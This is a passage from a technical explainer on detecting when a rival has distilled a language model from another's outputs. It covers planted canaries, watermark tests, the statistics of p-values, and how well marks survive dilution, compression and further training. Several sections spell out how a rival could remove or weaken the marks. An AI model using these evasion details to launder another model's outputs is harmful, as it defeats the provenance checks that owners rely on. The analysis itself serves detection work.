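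Frequency alone doesn't explain the difference between BLOOM and CroissantLLM. Twelve appearances in BLOOM's training text is about one per 28 billion tokens, while the traps that failed in CroissantLLM appeared more often, about once per 15 billion. Likely explanations are BLOOM's size, over 130 times that of CroissantLLM, and the use of random characters instead of ordinary words. The two groups also measured success differently, so their results aren't directly comparable.

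A rival that distils a model usually fine-tunes on far less text than this and goes through it several times, so a canary in that model's answers should need many fewer copies than one in a book or on a web page.

### Canaries that are harder to remove

Developers often delete repeated passages before training, which would remove most copies of an identical string. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore replaces the exact copies with varied versions of one trap. Wei and colleagues tried swapping ordinary letters for characters that look the same but have different computer codes. The swaps may turn the word "have" into four rare tokens instead of one common one. When the researchers chose the swaps separately for each word, the mark was about as strong as a 20-character random string. But a developer could erase it by converting the characters back, and the marks weakened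 one another when several publishers used the method.

Other methods alter the wording. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had language models reword whole documents, passage by passage, while adding a watermark. This worked well on books and encyclopedia articles and preserved their meaning, but like other watermarks, it was weaker on code. Larger models preserved the meaning better, but smaller ones left a stronger watermark because they were less certain about the next word.

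Rewording is mainly useful for text that already exists. For example, the publisher of a benchmark can mark its questions by rewording them before release, then later test whether a model trained on them. A company that sells access to a model doesn't need to reword its answers, because it can watermark them as the model writes them.

### A planted equation in reasoning traces

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, by Ma, Yeoh and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis, tested canaries in distillation. The teacher model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved problems from GSM8K. A second model, gpt-oss-120B, then rewrote 10% of the reasoning traces to include the statement "x137 = 666" somewhere inconspicuous, without changing the logic or the answer. Judging by the size of the dataset, that was about 520 of roughly 5,200 traces. The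 researchers then trained three student models on the traces for four epochs, using adapters.

The researchers tested a student by prompting it with "x137 =" and checking whether it answered "666". They compared this method with several others, most of which marked every trace. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of tests that detected the mark in a student trained on marked traces, followed by the percentage that falsely detected it in a model that wasn't. Each test used 20 queries.

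| Method | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted equation, trace rewritten | 91 | 100 / 2 | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Planted equation, inserted with added text around it | 89 | 100 / 2 | 52 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Green-list watermark | 71 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 88 / 0 |
| Secret choice of synonyms | 89 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 99 |

With only five queries, the rewritten traces still gave detection rates of 100%, 55% and 98%, with no false alarms. The teacher was slightly more accurate than without any mark, because the second model corrected some mistakes while rewriting the traces.

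The comparison puts the green-list watermark at a disadvantage because twenty answers of at most 1,024 tokens total at most about 20,000 tokens, whereas the earlier black-box tests scored hundreds of thousands. The table shows that a planted equation can be detected with far fewer queries, but not that a green-list watermark would fail in a longer test.

Each false-alarm rate comes from 100 repeats of the test on the same model with different random prompts, so it can't show how often the test would wrongly flag other models. The choice of 666 as the planted answer adds to this problem. Because 666 is a famous number, a model that wasn't trained on the planted outputs may still be more likely to write it than most other three-digit numbers. That might explain the 2% false-alarm rate for Llama-3.1-8B.

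Drawing the answer at random would fix this. Suppose the owner picks a random nine-digit number and prompts a suspect model for it 20 times. The model can give at most 20 different numbers, so if it never trained on the canary, the chance that one of them is correct is at most 20 in a billion, or 1 in 50 million, whichever numbers it tends to produce. This is the exact test in another form, and it works on a closed model because it needs only the text of the answers. It is still an open question how reliably a student would learn a nine-digit number from the same number of traces.

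Ma and colleagues also tried a pair in which the student names its teacher as "Canada Goose", and another in which it answers "yes" when asked whether it was distilled from watermarked outputs. Both worked on most students. The first would be much better evidence, since hardly any model would answer "Canada Goose" by chance, while a model that wasn't trained on those outputs might well answer "yes".

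### Canaries compared with watermarks

A judge with no training in statistics can understand a planted equation as easily as a fictitious street on a map. To accept a watermark test, the judge has to trust a calculation over thousands of tokens, none of which looks unusual. The canary also worked when only 10% of the traces carried it, while the basin test did no better than chance at 10%. The two experiments used different training settings, so the comparison is only rough, but a canary has the advantage that the verifier knows exactly what to ask for.

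Unlike a watermark, a canary sits in a few identifiable places that a rival could delete. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of removing theirs: deleting the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, paraphrasing the traces, and using a training method designed to remove watermarks. The canary remained detectable each time, and the students became worse at mathematics. Paraphrasing even made the canary easier to detect. But none of these methods targeted unusual strings that recur across unrelated problems. A rival that searched for such strings might well notice "x137" in hundreds of solutions to problems about apples and bus fares, and could delete it without losing anything useful.

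Canaries can also mislead honest customers. A meaningless equation is a small nuisance, but an invented drug interaction or court case could do real harm, especially if customers pass it on. Google limited this risk by using search terms that nobody was likely to type, and it would withdraw a planted page if its term became even mildly popular, according to Search Engine Land. A model's owner has less control, because the canary has to appear in answers to the ordinary questions that a rival would collect. As with fingerprinting, the owner could mark only the answers it gives to suspicious accounts, if it recognised those accounts in time. If it planted a different number for each account, a match would also identify the account.

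## How much confidence does a small p-value give?

To calculate a p-value, the verifier must state "no contact with the mark" as an exact null hypothesis. Xu and colleagues use the hypothesis that the suspect model's text is independent of the key. If the owner had drawn a different key and marked all its answers with it, an innocent model would behave the same way.

The owner drew the key at random, so, as with a random canary, the verifier doesn't need to know how models behave when they haven't been trained on the owner's text. A model may write "grey" far more often than other models do, but a random key is no more likely to favour "grey" after a given phrase than any other word.

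### Three ways to calculate it

Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5). The verifier scores n = 600,000 of the suspect's tokens and finds that 50.3% are green (g = 0.503). That is 301,800 green tokens, compared with about 300,000 expected by chance.

The binomial test treats each token as a coin toss, so the standard deviation is √(600,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 387, and the excess is 4.65 standard deviations. The bell-curve approximation gives a p-value of about 2 in a million, which is almost the same as the exact binomial sum because there are so many tokens and the split is even.

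Xu and colleagues use a more cautious formula based on Hoeffding's inequality:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²) = exp(−10.8)

This is about 2 in 100,000, or 12 times the binomial figure. At each position, the open-weight test adds up the probabilities the suspect model gives to all the green tokens, instead of counting green tokens. This sum can be any number between 0 and 1, so the binomial formula doesn't apply. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1 that average γ under the null hypothesis. Because the inequality has to cover the least favourable case, it usually understates the evidence.

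Both formulas assume that the scores are independent. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026), which marks the sequence of actions an AI agent takes, points out that correlated scores vary more than a binomial test allows for, so the test produces too many false positives. If the 600,000 scores came in identical pairs, only 300,000 would be independent, and the binomial p-value would rise from 2 in a million to 5 in 10,000.

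That paper's remedy is to score the same sequence under many random wrong keys and see where the real key ranks among them. Correlations within the sequence then affect every key alike, and the verifier doesn't need a formula for the score. The basin test ranks the real key against decoys for the same reason.

| Method | What it requires | P-value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial count | Independent yes-or-no scores | 1.7 × 10^−6 |
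| Hoeffding bound | Independent scores between 0 and 1 | 2.0 × 10^−5 |
| Rank among 999 decoys | Decoys drawn and treated exactly like the real key | 0.001 |

The last figure assumes that the real key beats every decoy, as it almost certainly would with this much evidence.

### The cost of more decoys

With M decoys, a rank test can't give a p-value below 1/(M + 1), no matter how far the real key outscores them.

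Lowering this floor takes a lot of computation in the basin test. According to *Watermark Basins*, each key takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), so a bank of 1,000 keys takes about 450 GPU-hours. A p-value of one in a million would require a million keys and about 450,000 GPU-hours, which is 51 years on one GPU or nearly three weeks on 1,000. The owner can reuse the bank until it changes the teacher or the probe, and testing each further suspect takes only about 1.6 GPU-hours. A large AI company could afford to build a million-key bank, but few independent verifiers could.

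Decoys take much less work for token counting, because the verifier can rescore the same answers under another key without generating new text. This works as long as the verifier's filter treats all keys alike.

### When an innocent model copies the question

A verifier who has logs of the teacher's outputs may want to ask the suspect model the same questions. If those questions carry the watermark too, the test can flag a model that was never trained on the teacher's text. The questions were watermarked in the 2024 Llama experiments because the teacher had written them as well as the answers.

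Suppose the suspect has to translate "The weather today was cold and grey" into French for one of the questions, and it begins by repeating the sentence. The teacher probably wrote "grey" because the key favours it after "cold and", so the repeated "grey" counts as green even if the suspect has never seen the teacher's text before. Over thousands of questions, such repetition can add many green words to the count.

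Sander and colleagues measured the effect on a student trained only on unmarked text. Although they took the usual precaution of scoring each combination of window and token only once, the average p-value in the black-box test was below 10^−30, where a valid test would average 0.5. In reading mode, where the suspect can copy from earlier in the passage, the average was 0.053.

The fix is a second rule for excluding tokens. In the black-box test, the verifier ignores any token whose watermark window appeared in the question. In reading mode, it ignores any token whose window appeared earlier in the text the model is reading. With both rules, the average p-values rose to 0.42 and 0.46. Sander and colleagues suspect that the small remaining bias comes from repeated phrases shorter than the window. The check used a single innocent student and a few dozen runs, so it could reveal a large error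 but not whether an innocent model gets a p-value of 10^−5 only once in 100,000 tests.

Ranking the real key against decoys wouldn't solve this problem. The copied phrases carry the real key's mark and none of the decoys' marks, so the real key would still rank first. The verifier has to use unmarked questions or leave out the copied windows.

A small error in the null hypothesis can produce a very small p-value even when no copying has occurred. Sander and colleagues ran the published code for an older method, which marks text through its choice of synonyms, on unmarked text. The p-value was 0.76 for 10 lines, 0.16 for 100 lines and about 10^−12 for 1,000 lines. The method assumes that synonyms occur at fixed rates in ordinary writing, which is only roughly true. The falling p-value looked like stronger evidence of a watermark, but it should have raised doubts about that assumption.

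### An average over keys and the one key in use

Even when the formula is right, the p-value describes an average over all the keys the owner might have drawn, but the owner uses one key for everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If 90% of keys never flag unmarked text and the other 10% flag a tenth of it, the average false-positive rate is the advertised 1%, but an owner who drew one of the bad keys would wrongly flag 10% of unmarked texts.

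Some keys produce more false positives than others because ordinary writing is full of common phrases. With a one-token window, a key might put "the" on the green list after "of" and do the same for many other common pairs. Almost any text would then contain more green tokens than expected, even without a watermark.

Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys for each watermark and tested them on unmarked passages from 12 collections of text, usually 10,000 passages from each. They set the false-positive rate at 1% and called a key bad if its actual rate was above 1.5%. On each scheme's worst collection, 14–15% of keys were bad for the green list, Gumbel-max and TextSeal, which all used a one-token window. About 5% were bad for a simple SynthID-Text detector and the researchers' own version of OpenAI's textGrain, which both used four-token windows. Longer windows help because each window recurs less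 often. But student models pick up watermarks with short windows most easily, so an owner who chooses a short window to catch distillation is also more likely to draw a bad key.

Testing a model involves far more text than testing a passage, which can make a slight bias look like overwhelming evidence. In an example from Fernandez and colleagues, a key raises the green share of unmarked text from 50% to 50.5%. Over 600,000 tokens, this would give a p-value of about 5 × 10^−15 for a model that was never trained on watermarked text. Scoring each combination of window and token only once across the whole test should prevent most of this, because a common phrase like "of the" then counts once instead of thousands of times. Fernandez and colleagues also tested 50 candidate keys in advance on 100 unmarked texts each and kept the one whose p-values were closest to what the theory predicts.

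*Watermark Basins* is the only one of these studies to report how the false-positive rate of a test for distilled models varies across a large set of keys. The researchers tested 129 clean runs, from 43 public models at three temperatures each, treating each of 1,000 keys in turn as the real one. In every clean run, 50 of the 1,000 keys must rank in the top 5%, so the false-positive rate averaged over keys is always 5%. But the same keys can rank in the top 50 in many runs, which gives those keys a false-positive rate above 5%.

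The median key flagged 4.3% of the clean runs, close to the nominal 5%. A tenth of the keys flagged about 10% or more, and the worst flagged 26%. With so many keys and so few runs, the worst key could reach about 13.5% by chance even if all the keys were equally good. The rest of the spread may come from related models getting similar scores, since 17 of the 43 models belong to the Qwen family.

These figures are for the 5% level, and nobody has measured a single key's false-positive rate at the 0.1% level that a serious accusation would need. A key that flagged none of 129 independent clean runs could still have a false-positive rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent clean models with no false positives. Xu and colleagues tested 100 student models trained on unmarked answers and found no more false positives than the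 Hoeffding bound allows, but 100 models are too few to check a rate as low as 0.1%.

### Guarding against a bad key

An owner that can't tell whether its key produces too many false positives can use a stricter threshold. Suppose a test flags at most 1 in 40,000 innocent texts, averaged over keys. Then at most 1 key in 200 can have a false-positive rate above 1 in 200. If there were more such keys, they alone would push the average above 1/200 × 1/200, which is 1 in 40,000. The chance of drawing one of those keys, or of getting a false positive from any other key, is therefore at most 1%.

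When Dao and colleagues applied this threshold, no bad keys remained for any watermark they could test this way. Detection fell modestly for 1,000-token passages. For Gumbel-max, the share of marked passages detected fell from 98.6% to 95.3%.

The same argument applies to models. In the 600,000-token example, the binomial result easily passes the stricter threshold, and the Hoeffding result barely passes it. The basin test would need a bank of 40,000 keys, which would take about 18,000 GPU-hours.

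Another option is to adjust the detector for the particular key, using text known to be unmarked. *DenMark* (2026) did this with its watermark for language models that generate text by diffusion. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the worst of 100 keys reached 0.98%. But the adjustment may not hold for other kinds of text. Dao and colleagues adjusted SynthID-Text's more advanced detector on web pages, and it worked well on other web pages from the same collection. On Python code, it flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples, averaged across keys. They believe that Google uses a version of this detector but couldn't confirm it. A provider's detector, if adjusted only on web pages, could therefore wrongly implicate a rival's coding model.

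### From a p-value to a belief

The chance that the suspect model was distilled depends on the p-value, on how likely distillation was before the test (the prior), and on how often the test detects distilled models. A p-value of 0.001 therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the model was distilled.

Suppose a company could test 100,000 models, of which 1,000 (1%) were distilled from the company's teacher model. The basin test with a one-token window has a power of 79% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it would flag 790 of the distilled models. It would also flag 99 of the other 99,000. A flagged model would therefore have an 89% chance (790 out of 889) of having been distilled from the teacher.

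If the key were badly calibrated and its true false-positive rate were 1%, the test would flag 990 innocent models, and the chance that a flagged model was distilled would fall to 44%. The verifier would see the same p-value of 0.001 in both cases. The next table gives this chance for three priors and a power of 79%.

| True false-positive rate | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
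| 0.1% | 89% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 44% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Calibration matters more here than power. With a three-token window, the basin test's power falls to 45%, but if the prior is 1% and the true false-positive rate is 0.1%, a flagged model still has an 82% chance of having been trained on the other model's text. The prior matters most, so a company that already has good reason to suspect one rival can rely on a positive result much more than a company that tests every model it can find.

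An extremely small p-value adds less evidence than it appears to. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a copied prompt, an unlucky key or a software error has produced a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on the other's text. Then even a p-value of 10^−30 isn't much stronger evidence than one of 0.001. If the prior probability of such training were 1%, a positive result would raise it to only about 91%, even if the test caught every model trained this way. Once the p-value is very small, checking the test on models known not to have been trained on the text is more useful than scoring more tokens. Many of the extreme figures from the 2024 experiments are also averages of log p over several texts. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that these averages describe a typical result and aren't strictly p-values.

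### Testing many models, keys and subjects

Suppose a company tests 50 models on five subjects, using each of the four keys it has used in production. That makes 1,000 tests. At a threshold of 0.001, it should expect one false positive even if none of the models was trained on its model's text and every key is well calibrated. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 63%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) finds the same problem when a detector checks text against many keys, since the paper's bound on the false-positive rate rises with the number of keys.

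The simplest correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This works for token counting, which can produce very small p-values. But the basin test with 999 decoys can't produce a p-value below 0.001, so the smallest possible corrected p-value is 0.05 after 50 tests and 1 after 1,000. A company that plans to run many basin tests needs to use more decoys or shorten its list of suspects.

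When the tests cover several subjects for one suspect, the verifier can instead combine the p-values with Fisher's method, described earlier. This works well when the mark shows up weakly in every subject, but less well when it shows up in only one. If the p-value is 0.001 for mathematics and 0.5 for each of four other subjects, Fisher's method gives 0.036, while the Bonferroni correction gives 0.005. The verifier should choose the method before seeing the results, since picking whichever gives the smaller p-value afterwards would be another uncorrected test.

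Repeating a positive test with new prompts guards against chance variation in the suspect's answers, but if the key happens to match the suspect's normal word choices, the new test will probably give a false positive too. A positive result for a second key that the owner had also used in production would be better evidence, because the two keys were chosen independently at random.

### Why a negative result clears nobody

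If a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival distilled its model, a negative basin test at the 0.1% level lowers that chance to 17% with a one-token window and 36% with a three-token window. These figures apply to the favourable conditions of the main experiment, in which all the training traces were marked and the verifier asked about the right subject with the right system prompt.

An outside verifier doesn't know whether those conditions hold, so it doesn't know the test's power against this suspect. For example, if it asked questions about code to a student trained on mathematics, a negative result should leave its estimate at about 50%, but the verifier couldn't tell from the result that it had asked about the wrong subject.

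## How much marked text is needed, and what weakens the mark?

Whether a test finds the mark depends on how much marked text the suspect model was trained on and how much of the model's output the verifier reads. The rival chooses how much marked text to train on, usually without knowing it is marked, and the verifier can only estimate the amount. But the verifier can choose to read more output, which can partly make up for a small share of marked text in the training data.

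Suppose a student trained only on marked text would pick green tokens 35% of the time in familiar windows, compared with 25% by chance. If only 5% of the training text is marked and the other 95% contains the same windows, the student learns a blend of the two, and the excess over chance shrinks in proportion, from 10 percentage points to half a point. The next table shows how many tokens the verifier would have to score for the expected result to reach a p-value of 10^−5.

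| Marked fraction | Expected green share | Tokens to score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 340 |
| 10% | 26% | 34,000 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 140,000 |
| 1% | 25.1% | 3.4 million |

If the marked fraction falls tenfold, the verifier needs a hundred times as much text. The verifier can't keep adding text indefinitely, because new combinations of window and token run out. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 Llama experiments, p-values levelled off after a certain number of tokens. A very small excess is also hard to distinguish from the slight bias that an unlucky key can produce in ordinary text.

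### What the experiments found

The studies below report either a p-value for a typical student model or, in *Watermark Basins*, the share of student models detected.

| Study and method | Access | Training text | Marked fraction | Text read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues, 2024, reading mode | Open-weight, supervised | 14 million tokens | 1% | Up to 225,000 tokens | p below 10^−30 |
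| Same study, reading mode | Open-weight, unsupervised | 14 million tokens | 5% | 225,000 tokens | p below 10^−5 |
| Same study, token counting | Black-box, supervised | 14 million tokens | 1% | 600,000 tokens scored of 1.5 million | p below 10^−10 |
| Same study, token counting | Black-box, unsupervised | 14 million tokens | 10% | 600,000 tokens scored of 1.5 million | p about 10^−5 |
| Sander and colleagues, 2026, reading mode | Open-weight, supervised | 1,991 to 2,408 reasoning traces | 100% | 1.4 to 2.2 million tokens | p as low as 3.7 × 10^−110, with TextSeal |
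| Xu and colleagues, fingerprinting | Open-weight, unsupervised | 7,473 short answers | 100% | New answers to the same problems | p about 0.01 |
| *Watermark Basins*, basin test | Black-box, unsupervised | 1,900 reasoning traces | 10% or less | 1 million tokens scored of 10 million | No better than chance |
| Same study, basin test | Black-box, unsupervised | 1,900 reasoning traces | 75% | 1 million tokens scored of 10 million | Over 90% caught at a 1% false-positive rate |

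In the 2024 experiments, access to the training text reduced the marked fraction needed from 5% to 1% for the open-weight test, and from 10% to 1% for the black-box test. The minimum for these supervised tests may be lower, since 1% was the smallest nonzero fraction tested.

Logs help much less when the student trained on only a small part of them. When 5% of the student's training text was marked, that text contained about 700,000 marked tokens. The p-value was below 10^−30 when these made up 10% of the verifier's logs (7 million tokens in total), but only about 10^−5.8 when they made up 0.1% (700 million tokens). The larger log gave hardly better evidence than having no logs. A company therefore gains little from keeping every answer it sells unless it can work out which accounts the rival used.

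Xu and colleagues also found that the evidence weakened as the marked fraction fell when they mixed fingerprinted answers with ordinary answers from the same teacher. The same was true of the plain green list. In supervised tests, where the verifier had the student's own training text, the verifier could still get strong evidence at low fractions, but fingerprinting outperformed the green list only when the marked fraction was moderate or high.

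The basin test did poorly at 10% marked text, while the 2024 black-box test reached about 10^−5 at the same fraction, but the basin test's student had seen less marked text. Ten percent of the training set in *Watermark Basins* is 190 traces, or perhaps half a million tokens, compared with 10,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, or about 1.4 million tokens, in the 2024 set. The later students also trained through adapters on text marked with a three-token window, which passes on a weaker trace than the two-token window used in 2024. So 10% is not a general limit for the basin test, and a one-token window might well lower it.

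Both studies kept the size of the training set fixed, so the marked fraction and the amount of marked text changed together, and the results don't separate their effects. The difference matters for a large rival, which could train on a huge amount of marked text that is still a small fraction of the total. The blending argument suggests that the fraction determines how strongly the student prefers the key's tokens in each window, while the amount determines how many windows it learns. The random-looking strings in BLOOM's training data show that a tiny fraction can sometimes be enough, but they don't show how well a watermark would do, because a long random string is much more distinctive than a slight preference for "grey".

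Students that make fewer passes through the marked text are also harder to detect. In *Watermark Basins*, a test with a 1% false-positive rate caught 78% of students that went through fully marked traces once, compared with nearly all of those that went through them three times.

### How many questions the verifier has to ask

For the 2024 black-box test, Sander and colleagues had the suspect write about 1.5 million tokens and scored 600,000 of them after filtering and removing repeats. They put this at around 10,000 queries, assuming 100 tokens per answer. (At exactly that length, 1.5 million tokens would take 15,000 queries.)

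The basin test uses fewer questions but longer answers. The suspect writes about 10 million tokens in reply to its 1,900 questions, and the test uses about a tenth of them. At $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $100.

Many of those questions may be unnecessary. The researchers also ran the test on smaller parts of the same students' output. With a one-token or two-token window, the basin test detected every student at a 1% false-positive rate once it had about 600,000 tokens of answers, or around 110 answers of average length. With a three-token window, the share detected from that much text was within 8 percentage points of its maximum, and the remaining improvement took about 17 times as much text.

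These students had trained only on marked text, so the figures are for an easy case. A verifier would want to read much more of the suspect's text if unmarked training text had diluted the mark. Even so, the suspect's text is usually the easier of the two quantities to increase, and a planted canary can take as few as 20 queries to detect.

### What the figures mean for a large distillation campaign

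Commercial distillation can involve far more text than any of these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

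A watermark test on the resulting models would probably find nothing from these exchanges, because they took place before Anthropic began to mark Claude's text. Now that Anthropic marks the output of older models too, a similar campaign could collect a lot of marked text. Estimating how much requires several assumptions, since Anthropic's post gives the number of exchanges but not their length or how the companies used them:

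- Each exchange contains 1,000 tokens written by Claude. A long mathematical solution can exceed 5,000, while a coding agent may write only a short command at each step.
- The rival keeps half the answers. In the TextSeal experiment, between 40% and 48% of traces passed the quality filter.
- Every answer carries the mark, and the rival uses all the answers it keeps to train one model.
- The fine-tuning set also contains 10 billion tokens of unmarked text. If the rival instead adds the answers to its pretraining set, that set contains 15 trillion tokens of other text.

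The set sizes are round numbers chosen for illustration, not figures for these companies.

| Campaign of the size attributed to | Exchanges | Marked tokens kept | Share of fine-tuning set | Share of pretraining set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 75 million | 0.7% | 0.0005% |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 1.7 billion | 15% | 0.01% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 6.5 billion | 39% | 0.04% |
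| Alibaba | 151 million | 75.5 billion | 88% | 0.5% |

The fine-tuning shares depend heavily on the assumed length of an exchange and the assumed amount of other text in the set. If the average exchange contained 200 tokens instead of 1,000, the Moonshot-sized campaign would supply 3% of the set, and at 5,000 tokens it would supply 46%. If the set contained 100 billion tokens of other text, the campaign's share would fall to under 2%.

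On the central estimate, the Moonshot-sized campaign would put the share of marked training text above the 10% that was enough for the 2024 black-box test without logs. The MiniMax-sized campaign would put it between 10%, where the basin test failed, and 75%, where the test detected over 90% of students. The DeepSeek-sized campaign would put it just below the smallest share detected in the studies above, but its 75 million marked tokens would still be over 100 times as many as the 2024 student had seen when 5% of its training text was marked.

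Logs could make a large difference here. Anthropic identified the accounts behind these campaigns, so in a similar case it could run a supervised test if it had kept the answers it sent to those accounts. But rivals can spread their requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. The company may then find only some of the accounts, or its logs may contain a lot of text that the rival never used.

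The estimate probably overstates the mark in other ways. Anthropic says that MiniMax targeted Claude's agentic coding and tool use, and that Moonshot's targets included coding. Watermarks are usually weaker in code than in prose. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which would produce scores for reinforcement learning but not necessarily any text for the student model to imitate.

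If the answers went into pretraining, even a campaign the size of Alibaba's would supply only half of the lowest marked fraction tested in 2024, and one the size of MiniMax's would supply less than a twentieth of it. Pretraining text is largely written by people, which helps the verifier, because human text diluted the mark less than unmarked AI text did in the Llama experiments. But if only 0.04% of the text were marked, the verifier would need to score about 2 billion tokens by the simple calculation at the start of this section, and would run out of useful combinations long before that.

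None of the studies in the table tested distillation at the scale of a leading commercial model. Their largest student had 13 billion parameters, and no training set exceeded 20 million tokens. Even the DeepSeek-sized campaign would supply several times that much marked text. More text should help the student learn the key's preferences, and in 2024 a 13-billion-parameter student showed a slightly stronger trace than a 7-billion-parameter one. But a commercial developer has more unmarked text to mix in and usually puts the model through further training. These experiments can't show whether the trace would be stronger or weaker overall.

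### Compression

Developers often compress a model before release so it needs less memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. *Watermark Basins* applied both methods to 100 distilled students and repeated the basin test for a three-token window.

| Change to the student | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Caught at 1% false positives (%) | Caught at 0.1% false positives (%) |
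|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 95 | 80 |
| 8-bit weights | 70.0 | 99 | 85 |
| 10% of weights pruned | 77.3 | 94 | 77 |
| 20% of weights pruned | 57.6 | 82 | 49 |
| 4-bit weights, NF4 format | 41.2 | 79 | 40 |
| 4-bit weights, integer format | 45.4 | 25 | 10 |
| 30% of weights pruned | 28.9 | 26 | 7 |

Light compression barely affected detection. The changes that kept the test from detecting the mark also ruined the students' ability to do mathematics, so a rival would gain little from them. This may not hold for all 4-bit models, because other 4-bit methods usually preserve much more of a model's accuracy, and the study didn't test whether they also preserve the mark.

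To explain the result, the researchers measured how compression moves the weights. Every compression method moved them at least 1,000 times further at right angles to the watermark direction than along it. This fits their account of a watermark basin but supports it only weakly, because in a space with billions of dimensions, almost any change unrelated to the key will be nearly at right angles to a given direction.

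### Further training

A rival may also keep training its model after distillation, whether or not it suspects a watermark. Sander and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a student first trained on data that was 10% marked. They fine-tuned it again on the human-written conversations in OASST1, then ran reading mode without the student's original training text. The average p-value rose from about 10^−15 to about 10^−8, which is much weaker evidence but still strong.

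The 2026 study compared two kinds of further training. In fine-tuning, the students learned to imitate new unmarked text, either 1,900 reasoning traces on code and science or 1,206 on mathematics in eight languages. In reinforcement learning, they wrote their own answers and were rewarded for correct ones. The table gives the percentage of students detected at a 1% false-positive rate. The first figure in each pair is for a one-token window, the second for a three-token window.

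| Further training | Basin test | Token counting | Reading mode on the original training traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on code and science | 1 / 1 | 15 / 3 | 82 / 95 |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics | 16 / 4 | 34 / 5 | 97 / 100 |
| Reinforcement learning on school mathematics | 100 / 93 | 42 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Reinforcement learning on logic puzzles | 100 / 100 | 14 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
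| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 100 / 100 | 57 / 0 | 100 / 100 |

The basin test did no better than chance after fine-tuning on code and science, and it missed most students after the multilingual training. Token counting held up better with a one-token window, which is another reason for a verifier to run both tests. The extra fine-tuning raised the students' accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 1 to 7 percentage points, although the code and science traces lowered their scores on harder competition problems by 1 to 4 points. A developer might do such training anyway to add new abilities, so a negative black-box test is weak evidence that a model with a long training history was not trained on the marked text.

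The mark was still readable after reinforcement learning, but the training was light. It moved the students' weights roughly 10 to 100 times less than fine-tuning did and changed their GSM8K accuracy by less than 3 points. At the stricter 0.1% false-positive rate, the basin test detected about half of these students with a three-token window, compared with 80–88% in the study's larger groups without further training. Each reinforcement learning group had only 10 to 20 students, so the difference may be partly due to chance. These experiments don't establish that a mark would survive the far longer reinforcement learning that leading developers run.

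The last column of the table needs similar caution because fine-tuning changes how a student writes, so its answers may no longer contain the contexts in which it learned the key's preferences. Reading mode avoids this problem by giving the student the teacher's exact text. For example, if the student used to write "The weather today was cold and grey" but now gives a temperature instead, its answers contain nothing to score. When it is given the original text, its prediction after "cold and" may still favour "grey".

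*Watermark Basins* describes these results as evidence that the mark survives in the weights, but its appendix notes that they show only that the student retains the particular traces. In tests of reading mode on new prompts after fine-tuning, the share of students detected fell by 41 to 87 percentage points. The 2024 student still showed a clear sign of the mark on text outside its training data, but all its weights had been trained on a larger collection with a two-token window. A verifier may therefore need both the weights and the original answers to find the mark after further fine-tuning if the student learned from fewer traces.

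Rewording the teacher's text before training also weakens the trace.

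## Does a positive test show deliberate copying?

An accusation of deliberate copying rests on five separate claims. A watermark test can support the claims about the model, but it provides little evidence of what the developer knew or was allowed to do.

| Claim | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect's answers carry the mark | A small p-value from a test that the verifier has checked on innocent models | An unlucky key, copied prompts or a software error |
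| The suspect trained on marked text | The key is random and secret, so a model has almost no other way to learn its preferences | The product looks up marked text while answering, or forwards questions to the teacher |
| The teacher wrote that text | Only the teacher's owner holds the key | Someone imitated the watermark |
| The developer knew what it was collecting | Account records, internal documents, witnesses | The text came from web pages, bought data or another model |
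| Collecting or using the text broke a rule | A contract or law that applied to this developer | The developer had permission, or never agreed to the terms |

*Watermark Basins* treats a positive result as evidence of distillation. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect's answers on the tested subject contain no information about the production key, and it argues that any such information can only have come through the teacher's text. In the experiments, the researchers playing the rival collected that text from the teacher themselves, so any student trained on it had been distilled deliberately. Customers of a commercial model publish its text, sell it and paste it into other programs, so a developer could train on that text without meaning to copy the model. Xu and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether the student trained on any text with the mark.

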